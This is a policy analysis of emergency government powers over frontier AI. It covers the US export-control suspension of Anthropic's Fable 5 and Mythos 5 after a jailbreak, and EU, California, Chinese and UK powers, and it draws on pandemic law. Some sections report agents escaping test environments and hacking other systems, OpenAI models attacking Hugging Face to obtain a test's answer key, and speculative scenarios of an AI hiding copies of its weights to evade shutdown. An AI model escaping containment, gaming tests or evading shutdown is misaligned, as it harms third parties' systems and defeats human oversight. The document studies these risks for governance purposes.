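The clearest case of urgent government action on AI began on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Congress had passed no law for such situations, so the department used export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. A note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

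### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. The general public got Fable, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems.

The US Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it ordered the company to suspend access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

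Officials gave more than one account of the danger. According to Freifeld and Shepardson, in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in the letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not mention cybersecurity, but David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, did. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown how to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or pull the model, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Semafor's *US releases powerful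 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports a further worry, that Anthropic had shared Mythos with partners too close to China.

All these accounts could be true, but a ban on foreign nationals fits none of them well. It was too narrow to address jailbreaks, which Americans can use as easily as foreigners can. If the worry was Chinese or Russian intelligence, the ban was far too broad, since it also covered Canadians and Anthropic's researchers.

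The partner was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including a Chinese one, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

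Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its 12 June statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor, known vulnerabilities, not exploit code. But its later claim is specific enough for the government or a competitor to check. If the claim is right, the order took away a capability that attackers could easily get elsewhere.

### Is using a model an export?

An agency that wants to restrict exports would normally publish a rule and invite comments. The Export Administration Regulations also let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect immediately. According to the law journal Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China.

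Bloomberg published the letter to Anthropic on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the same section of the statute (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

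The regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Fable a question receives only an answer and never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

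Commerce's best reply is that access gives the technology away gradually through distillation, in which a competitor puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard essay responds by comparing this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes recover the source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from this kind of export.

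Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they help someone build a cyberweapon. This is more promising, but Commerce required a licence for the models themselves and did not identify any such answers in its letter.

Rozenshtein thought the legal framework plausible on its face, though he wrote a day before the letter became public, but he doubted that remote use of a model was an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which would hardly have been necessary if the law already covered such use. Like the eviction moratorium, the order relied on a statute written for other purposes to justify a very large measure, and the courts have become less willing to accept that.

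### No outside review

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

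He credited such evaluations to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, because even strong safeguards may be too weak for a sufficiently dangerous model. But no one can tell whether CAISI's assessment supported the order without seeing it, and Commerce gave Anthropic no technical details with the letter.

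A court would have had trouble filling that gap quickly. The export control statute exempts the Commerce Department from the general law for challenging agency decisions, so challengers are left mainly with constitutional claims and the argument that the department exceeded its powers. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a lawsuit that an American legal technology company with Canadian developers filed anyway on 23 June. The company argued, among other things, that using a model through the cloud is not a release of technology. The controls ended a week later, so the case could become moot before any judge settles the question, as the litigation over Title 42 did.

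### The terms of return

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos to its own foreign employees and to more than 100 American companies and agencies, including their foreign staff. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main one. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

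Lutnick's letter recorded promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department* quotes him as writing that Anthropic would look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic separately offered officials earlier access to powerful new models and a large amount of computing power for testing them. It also began to draft a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would probably have scored low on the first measure.

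### The withdrawal under the five tests

The order came faster than almost any government action on COVID-19. Commerce acted three days after the models' release, and Anthropic complied within hours. Spain's lockdown came 44 days after WHO declared an international emergency, and the first American stay-at-home order came after 49. The order was faster partly because Commerce had to reach only one company, which could switch the models off centrally. The government also already knew something about the models, because Anthropic had announced an earlier Mythos model's hacking abilities in April and officials had helped to test Fable's safeguards before its release.

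The order's legality is doubtful. Commerce did name a statute on the day it acted, unlike Denmark's ministers when they ordered the mink cull, but the public learned which one only because a news organization obtained the letter. Anthropic had to obey before it knew the detailed reasons, so its right to object was of little use at first, which is close to what Dyzenhaus calls a grey hole.

Anthropic complied fully with the order, and even excessively, since Americans lost access too although the order was aimed at foreigners. It is much less clear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. The improved classifier is a real gain, though a request with a short deadline might have produced it too, if Anthropic had been willing. But for at least two weeks, the partners who used Mythos for defence had to work without it, while attackers could still use other models that could do what Amazon had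 reported.

The restrictions ended far sooner than the eviction moratorium or the border expulsions, but no rule required them to. The letter set no expiry date, and the controls lasted until the government was satisfied. Anthropic's promises about future models have no end date either. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) warns in its title against reading too much into the settlement.

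The order's weakest point was accountability. Congress held one hearing that touched on it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained there that the government increasingly made major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

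### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the withdrawal, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which seemed to promise a gentler approach. The order told agencies to create a framework that would let developers give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Section 3 of the order has two stages, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. National security agencies first build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. Developers may then ask whether an unreleased model is powerful enough to qualify. The government and the developer can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early.

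The order stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But on 26 June OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had planned an open launch. He did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

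Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single step does. The government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it. Companies can refuse, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, applies the same label and lists what outsiders still could not find out, such as which models the framework covers, who may see its text, and whether a participating company can still share a model with foreign governments. Conner wrote both pieces, so they are not independent opinions. But a commentator at a think tank with quite different politics had reached the same view by June, in Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

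The best evidence for the claim is Kessler's answer to a congressman who asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward voluntarily. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. By warning of a penalty for companies that declined, he made the voluntary process close to a requirement.

"Licensing" is in one way too generous a word, though, because a normal licensing system has published criteria and usually lets applicants appeal if they fail. The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, an organization that campaigns against abuses of executive power, sued in September to obtain it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

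There are good reasons to keep some of the review process secret, because developers could learn from a published hacking test how to pass it, and attackers could learn what to look for. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a sensible compromise in which the tests stay classified but the government publishes a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers know whether their model will be reviewed. Without a public threshold, officials could treat two similar companies differently and nobody outside would know. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a president who names one political party a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other. This example is speculative, but nothing in the public rules would prevent it.

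Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the executive order as part of a wider pattern of governing by broad discretion rather than ordinary rulemaking. British ministers made a similar choice in 2020, when they used the public health statute that required the fewest votes. In the American case, however, the formal policy was voluntary, and the compulsion came from a separate law that did not mention AI.

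### Agents that left their test environments

The alarm over Fable was about what people might do with a model. A second group of incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into other systems. In August, the Center for American Progress cited "rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for Congress to legislate.

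By mid-October the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web, which relied on a report by Euronews. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of them, possibly before the end of the month. If it does so by then, the investigations will begin about four months after the incidents became public. That is a normal pace for a regulator that wants its decision to survive in court, but it would be much too slow if an agent were still at large.

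### What the EU can do

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office, but its definition of a serious incident leaves gaps. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the Act defines serious incidents only for AI systems, meaning set-ups that people can put to use, and not for the models inside them. An agent being tested in a company's laboratory does not clearly fit this definition. The listed harms are also severe, such as death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, so a break-in that did little damage might not count.

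Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had its own power to evaluate a general-purpose model and ask the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some lawyers doubt that these powers cover the agent incidents, because the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The exemption is meant to let developers experiment without asking permission, and a failed containment test is arguably that kind of experiment. This argument is strong for an unreleased model but weaker for one that customers were already using. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The drafters had planned trials in mind, but a company whose agent has entered a stranger's computer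 would find it hard to argue that its test was confined to the laboratory.

The exemption leaves a gap whichever side is right about these cases. An agent could do its worst damage before its developer starts selling it, when a power to take models off the market would be useless.

### California, China and the United Kingdom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

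Under the law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an incident in which an agent broke into another company's network and hurt nobody would probably not qualify on that ground. The incident could still qualify if the model had deceived its developer to escape monitoring and had thereby shown a greater risk of catastrophe. The reports go to an emergency office, but the law does not let that office shut anything down. In Congress, a proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to pass reports of serious incidents on to congressional leaders.

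China's National Emergency Response Plan, which its leadership revised in February 2025, lists AI among the dangers officials should prepare for. This puts AI into the same planning system as epidemics and natural disasters, with responsibilities and levels of severity that officials already know. The plan mainly assigns tasks, while the powers to close sites or requisition property come from statutes, above all the Emergency Response Law. Under that law, the government that starts emergency measures also decides when to stop them, which allows fast action but is the same flaw that Hungary's enabling act of 2020 had.

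In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, described a gap in the government's powers over AI emergencies and proposed new ones. The triple lock in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires that an emergency has begun or is about to begin, and the Act defines an emergency as a threat of serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. An attack that cuts off electricity or payments would qualify, but a stolen model, or an agent that has quietly copied itself to other computers, might not qualify until it was close to causing harm, when an order would be less useful. Ministers could tell British data centres to switch machines off, but would struggle to make an American company withdraw or repair a model.

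In an AI crisis, ministers would at least find it harder to avoid the 2004 Act's strict safeguards than they did in 2020, because there is no obvious equivalent of the 1984 health statute for AI.

### Emergency powers and ordinary regulation

A true emergency power has a defined trigger, a time limit and some review by people who did not take the decision. The main powers over AI compare as follows:

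| Power | Trigger | Time limit | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| US "is informed" letter | BIS's own finding of risk | None | Very limited |
| US pre-release framework | Unpublished | Up to 30 days' access before release | None known |
| EU power to restrict a model | The Commission considers it necessary | None | EU courts |
| California reporting law | A critical safety incident | Not applicable, since it restricts nothing | Courts, if the state seeks a penalty |
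| UK Civil Contingencies Act | The triple lock | 30 days | Parliament within 7 days, and the courts |

Only the British Act meets all three conditions, but Parliament did not write its emergency powers with AI in mind, and nobody has used them. The EU's power is ordinary product regulation that the Commission could apply urgently. The American letter is also ordinary regulation, designed for shipments of sensitive goods, but Commerce used it as if it were an emergency power. This let Commerce act quickly without the limits that apply to emergency powers.

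The Center for American Progress proposes those limits. It accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Its proposal would make the government disclose any such restriction, let the company challenge it in court and perhaps let Congress override it. These rules would apply whichever statute the president used. This last condition is the most important because the British and Canadian safeguards did not apply in the pandemic when governments acted under other laws.

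### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

A few days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block the release of any model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. Rozenshtein quotes him as wanting protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June the company repeated its support for such a power under a fair and transparent statute, but said the order it had just received did not meet that standard.

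In November Amodei went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed legislation requiring the leading AI companies to have risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the company. The government would be able to block risky training as well as risky releases. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

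A power over training would close the gap left by the EU's research exemption, because it applies before there is a finished model that could escape or be stolen by a spy. It would also be harder to use well, because officials would have to predict the dangers of a model that nobody can yet test, and a mistaken order could waste months of a company's work. The waiting period is ordinary regulation, because it would apply even if nothing had gone wrong. The blocking power could become a true emergency power if the statute made each order expire and let a court review it quickly.

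Axios reported in December that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, often by burdening their smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable for the parts of the plan that are expensive to follow, such as resident evaluators. Large companies are also already helping to write standards, such as the draft scale for jailbreaks. The worry is less convincing for the blocking power, which would first affect the leading companies, including Amodei's own.

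Sacks had also defended the June order, in which the government used a private letter to withdraw a commercial model. He could answer that a rare intervention burdens the industry less than permanent rules do. But Anthropic got its models back after two weeks of daily talks with the government, and a small company without such access would be better off with published criteria and review by a judge.

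## Which features of pandemic law carry over to AI

The US government stopped two AI models in June 2026 with a letter written under export law. Many writers on AI emergencies want governments to prepare something better, and several use health and disaster law as a template. They mostly borrow its planning methods and its system for raising an international alarm. They say much less about the rules that limit emergency powers, such as expiry dates and parliamentary votes.

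### What the proposals borrow

Wasil and colleagues recommend a unit for AI modelled on the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which the White House had when they wrote in 2024. That office's job was to detect biological threats, make sure federal plans existed and keep the president informed. The AI unit would have regular drills and written triggers for its plans. They illustrate the need with a loss-of-control scenario in which a company's new system speeds up its AI research tenfold and the company's evaluators cannot tell whether the system is deceiving them. Some alarmed employees do not know which official to call.

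Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American policy institute, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of these incidents and on warning signs, and that governments consider making reporting compulsory. These proposals correspond to the early steps of the International Health Regulations (IHR), before anyone declares an emergency.

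The law scholar Jon Truby also borrows the IHR's alarm. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, the first of his two essays for TIME, cites the IHR alongside treaties on nuclear accidents, emergency satellite equipment and cybercrime. His playbook would have shared triggers, a severity scale, a coordinator within the United Nations and crisis messages sent by authenticated radio. The second essay, according to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, adds a single authorized channel for communicating with a superintelligent system that has escaped.

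Truby thinks governments already have the legal tools they need and don't require complicated new institutions. An essay published by the National University of Singapore argues instead for a permanent international AI agency that would maintain a shared body of evidence and support common standards for reporting incidents. Truby's plan could start sooner, but a coordinator without technical staff would depend on companies for nearly all its information. He is also too optimistic about the legal tools. *The Law of Stop* (2026) finds that no American instrument written for AI provides an institutional means of stopping a running system.

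In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues expect little international agreement until a crisis forces it. They want states to draft treaties now and keep them ready. Their example is a US-led proposal to phase down a group of gases called HFCs, which was drafted years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. The Pandemic Agreement is a less encouraging precedent, as it is still unsigned because of a dispute over sharing pathogens and vaccines. A draft AI treaty could easily get stuck on who receives access to the models.

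Eight features of pandemic law could serve as parts of an AI regime, though few would work unchanged:

| Feature | What happened in pandemics | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to notify | WHO first learned of COVID-19 through unofficial channels | Altered, with the duty on companies |
| Expert committee | Committees applied the criteria inconsistently and sometimes delayed the alarm | Altered, to review the alarm after it sounds |
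| Graded alarm | Governments seemed to respond more to the word "pandemic" than to the formal declaration | Altered, with levels tied to action |
| Non-binding advice | Many governments waited, or closed borders against it | Not at all for stopping a system |
| National decrees | They were quick to make, but some lacked a legal basis | Altered, and addressed to companies |
| Sunset clauses | They did little where the government controlled the renewal vote | Altered, because the danger may have no visible end |
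| Legislative approval | It often came after the rules were in force | Whole, for orders that last more than a few days |
| Built-in inquiry | Canada's reported within a year | Whole, with a shorter deadline |

### Who must report, and what

The IHR put the duty to report on states because health ministries hear about most outbreaks first. An AI developer will often be the only one to see that its system has done something dangerous. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls this "detection asymmetry". The developer sees the event but not the damage it does elsewhere, and the people who could see the damage do not know about the event. Developers also have the least reason to report such events.

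A reporting duty on states alone would achieve little, because the government might have nothing to pass on. Companies would have to tell a national authority, which would tell other governments. The IHR deadlines are worth keeping in some form. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) values them because compulsory, timed reports give everyone the same information while the facts are still uncertain.

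Besides its four questions, Annex 2 of the IHR has a useful list of diseases that states must always report, even if there is only a single case. They include smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI, covering help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the removal of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. Most current AI rules, by contrast, require a report only after harm occurs. California's law, for example, counts stolen weights as a critical incident only if harm follows.

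The team applied all eight of its criteria to ten incidents. Under the criteria, five warranted international coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted no international response. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events, such as a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude. The test was small, and the team applied criteria it had designed itself, so other assessors might have reached different results.

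One of the rejected cases was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin. It failed the first criterion because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Truby would include such cases because he thinks governments must be able to act while AI is only one of several plausible causes. He is right about reporting, and health law treats unexplained illness the same way. But suspicion is a poor basis for shutting down a company's product. A sensible rule would require the company to report a serious incident as soon as it suspects one, and would require better evidence before any restriction.

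An alarm does not suit harms that have no clear start or end, because it would either never sound or never stop. For example, OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating such harms as banks treat fraud, by setting a tolerated level and reacting when losses exceed it. This is a task for ordinary regulation rather than emergency law.

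Finally, an AI regime needs a rule like the one in the IHR that let WHO act on unofficial reports in December 2019. Victims of an attack, cloud providers and a company's own staff may know something that the company's managers would rather not disclose. Wasil and colleagues propose regular interviews with employees and a hotline staffed by specialists, while Somani and colleagues recommend legal protection for whistleblowers.

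### An escaped agent: an illustration

In this invented case, a company testing an unreleased AI agent learns from its logs that the agent has left the test environment. The agent used stolen passwords to enter the servers of a software firm in another country and worked there for six hours before the company cut off its access. Nobody yet knows whether the agent copied its weights to another machine.

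Whether the escaped agent's impact counts as serious depends on whether an official is supposed to rate actual or potential harm. The known damage is slight, since the agent read some files and changed a few settings. Officials can count the sick and the dead in an epidemic, but the worst possible harm from the agent may leave no trace for weeks. Gomez and colleagues met this problem with an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. They rated the actual harm two or three on their five-point scale, and the potential harm four or five.

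Whether an event is unusual or unexpected depends on how common such events are and on what the AI agent was told to do. An escape would have been extraordinary a few years ago, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed escapes in 2026. If the company had told the agent to find weaknesses in a network, the break-in was partly what the company requested and is therefore less unexpected.

Whether there is a significant risk of international spread is a much less useful question for AI than for a disease, because almost any incident on the internet crosses borders. The agent has already crossed one, so the literal answer is yes. A better question would be whether a copy of the system might be running where its developer cannot switch it off.

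The AI equivalent of a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions would be a significant risk that other governments block the company's products. They might well do so, but as much because of commercial rivalry as because of the agent.

Two positive answers are enough under Annex 2, so the company would probably have to report, which is the right result. The questions are much less help in deciding whether to declare an international emergency, because that depends mainly on where the agent's weights are. Switching the agent off ends the incident if it ran only on the company's own computers, but no order to the company will be enough if it copied itself to other computers. To rule out a copy, engineers would have to search records that the agent may have altered.

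A real case had some of the same uncertainty. Obsolete's *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know* describes how OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get the answer key to a test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions. Outsiders did not know how OpenAI had prompted the models, so they could not tell whether the models had taken an instruction to demonstrate hacking too far or had found a new way to cheat.

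The IHR allow three days for assessing and reporting an event, which would be too long for an AI agent that can take thousands of actions in that time. A brief warning within an hour or so of discovery, followed by a fuller report the next day, would work better.

### Experts, levels and rivals

Chatham House would give the government institutes that test AI models a role like that of WHO's Emergency Committee, because the institutes already work together and have agreements with the leading companies. But those agreements also leave the institutes dependent on the companies they would have to judge. Industry experts would have a more direct conflict of interest, since a finding against one company helps its competitors.

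The harder problem is trust between governments. If an American institute announced that a Chinese model had escaped, Chinese officials might suspect an attempt to damage a competitor, and American officials would probably be as suspicious of a similar Chinese announcement. Chatham House says COVID-19 led to so little lasting cooperation partly because the virus's origins were disputed and expertise was politicized. Wilkinson and colleagues also think China cannot currently accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods.

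A committee could avoid some of this dispute by starting with evidence from outside the developer, such as the victims' logs and the traffic between servers. It should include experts nominated by both countries, just as the IHR provide for one from the affected state. Each government would need to accept only that the attack had happened, even if it doubted the other's honesty. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a Chinese standards committee issued a guide to emergencies in generative AI services in September 2025. Each country may therefore have officials who would recognize the problem, though they would need a direct line to each other before a crisis began.

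In an AI crisis, one named official should be able to raise the alarm within the hour, without waiting for the committee to meet. WHO raised the alarm before its committee met in the Ebola emergency of 2026. The committee should publish its reasons for confirming or cancelling the alarm soon afterwards. It would be most useful later, when someone has to decide whether the danger has passed.

Pandemic alarm levels describe how bad an outbreak is, which can leave ministers unsure how to respond. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) instead bases its three levels on the response. Class 0 covers measures affecting at most a single data centre. Class 1 includes restrictions on networks, cloud computing and robots. Class 2 means shutting down essential infrastructure, such as power. This gives ministers a much clearer idea of what to do. But the boundaries between classes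 are admittedly unclear, and the scheme needs a lower level, like the "early action alert" that IHR negotiators dropped, for incidents that require only information.

Even rough levels may help governments cooperate. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups paid into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Contributions collapsed when the players did not know how much was needed, even among those who wanted to cooperate and understood the stakes. Real governments have more ways to bargain than players in an experiment, but they are more likely to act together if they have agreed beforehand on what each level requires. Mengesha proposes a registry where companies and public agencies would file plans stating what would make them act and what they would do.

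### Advice, orders and automatic stops

WHO's non-binding advice goes to 196 parties, almost all of which can act usefully against a disease on their own territory. The leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, so advice to stop a model matters mainly to one or two governments. If the government concerned refuses, the system will keep running even if every other party agrees to the advice. Non-binding advice is still suitable for defence, because every country can repair vulnerable software or switch its power grid to manual control, and has its own reasons to do so.

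Some proposals overlook this limit. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) names the IHR Emergency Committee as a model for a joint response that could suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of AI models and freeze financial flows. The committee has no power to order such measures. An international body could do so only if the United States and China agreed to be bound by its decisions, and neither seems close to agreeing.

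National orders are more promising. A lockdown needs the cooperation of millions of people, but an order to withdraw a model may need that of only one company. Anthropic complied with the June letter within hours. Such an order also restricts personal freedom much less. According to TIME, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wants British ministers to be able to demand information from technology companies and restrict public access to their models in an emergency.

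However, orders that affect few people may also receive less scrutiny. Everyone noticed the lockdowns, so voters, journalists and opposition parties had reason to question them. Few people would notice an order that delayed an unreleased model, and the company might keep quiet to stay on good terms with the government. The law should therefore require the government to publish each order, without any technical details that attackers could use.

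Orders to developers also stop working once somebody has copied the weights. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) explains that shutting down a system confined to data centres is relatively straightforward, while one spread across personal computers could be effectively impossible to find. An epidemic may slow as people become immune or change their behaviour, but a copied file stays usable. Governments would then have to turn to cloud providers, network operators and eventually the public, so the burden falls mainly on developers only if the response succeeds early. Gruetzemacher warns that a Class 2 shutdown could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

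In some cases, even a response within an hour is too slow. Gruetzemacher proposes automatic circuit-breakers for accidents, such as several AI systems setting off a chain of failures faster than people can intervene. The idea is modeled on stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors, which shut down automatically when readings leave the safe range. He recommends deliberate escalation, a practice borrowed from nuclear strategy, against a system that resists control. Senior officials would authorize each more severe step and keep it in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

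The distinction is useful, but responders may not be able to make it in the first hour, because a chain of errors and a deliberate attack can look alike. An attacker might also set off an automatic shutdown on purpose. The safest automatic measures are therefore narrow and easy to reverse, such as cutting one agent's access to the internet. Pandemic law has no measures that act this fast. Chatham House would go further and have emergency powers themselves start automatically under defined conditions. That seems unwise for powers that officials cannot quickly undo, because a faulty sensor could then put a country under emergency rule.

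### When is it over?

Health officials can declare an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. There is no equivalent rule for declaring an AI crisis over. Gruetzemacher describes a speculative scenario in which an AI system hides pieces of its weights on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the system when governments relax their restrictions. Officials could not easily prove that this had not happened.

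A sunset clause on emergency powers can fail in two ways in an AI crisis. If the powers lapse on a fixed date, a contained AI system may become active again. If the government can renew them whenever it cannot rule out danger, they may never end, because it can never rule out danger completely. Hungary's government renewed its state of emergency for years by saying that the consequences of the war in Ukraine had not changed.

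The law should treat the general emergency power separately from any particular restriction. The power to give urgent orders should lapse after about thirty days unless the legislature renews it. A ban on running one dangerous model could last longer, but only if the government moved it into ordinary law, with published criteria and a right to challenge it in court. The government should have to produce new evidence at each renewal.

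Legislative approval needs less adaptation. No parliament can vote within minutes, but the British Civil Contingencies Act allows seven days for approval and Ackerman's scheme one or two weeks, which is soon enough for any order that lasts. Much of the evidence would be secret, so a committee with opposition members might have to examine it first, as Denmark's epidemic committee examines health rules. Legislative approval may therefore be a weaker check than in a pandemic, as Ginsburg and Versteeg expect of security crises generally.

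Legislatures may also have to prepare for an emergency that stops them from working. Frazier's law journal article *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (2024) points out that 35 American state constitutions contain "continuity of government" provisions based on a federal template from the Cold War. These provisions let legislators take extraordinary steps to keep the state running after an enemy attack or, in some states, a disaster. Legislatures have rarely used them, so courts have not settled what triggers them or how far they extend. Frazier wants scholars and legislators to clarify them before an AI attack on essential systems makes the question urgent. He adds that legislatures have mattered more since COVID-19 because many states have moved emergency power away from governors.

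This is good advice for a narrow problem. An attack by a foreign state would probably fit the words "enemy attack", but an escaped system with no enemy behind it probably would not. The provisions could help a state replace officials or move its capital, but they would not stop the system, which might be running in another state or abroad. Because some of the provisions let legislators set aside constitutional procedures, any amendment should also specify when that power ends.

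### Finding out what happened

Canada's automatic inquiry would suit AI well if it were required for any serious restriction, whichever law the government used. Much of the evidence would be in a company's logs, which the company could routinely delete, so an emergency order should also require it to preserve its records and the version of the model involved.

The inquiry would have to be faster than Britain's, which reported on the first lockdown more than five years after it began. After that long, the AI model involved would be obsolete and many of its engineers would have changed jobs. It seems reasonable to require a first technical report within ninety days and a judgment on ministers within a year, as in Canada.

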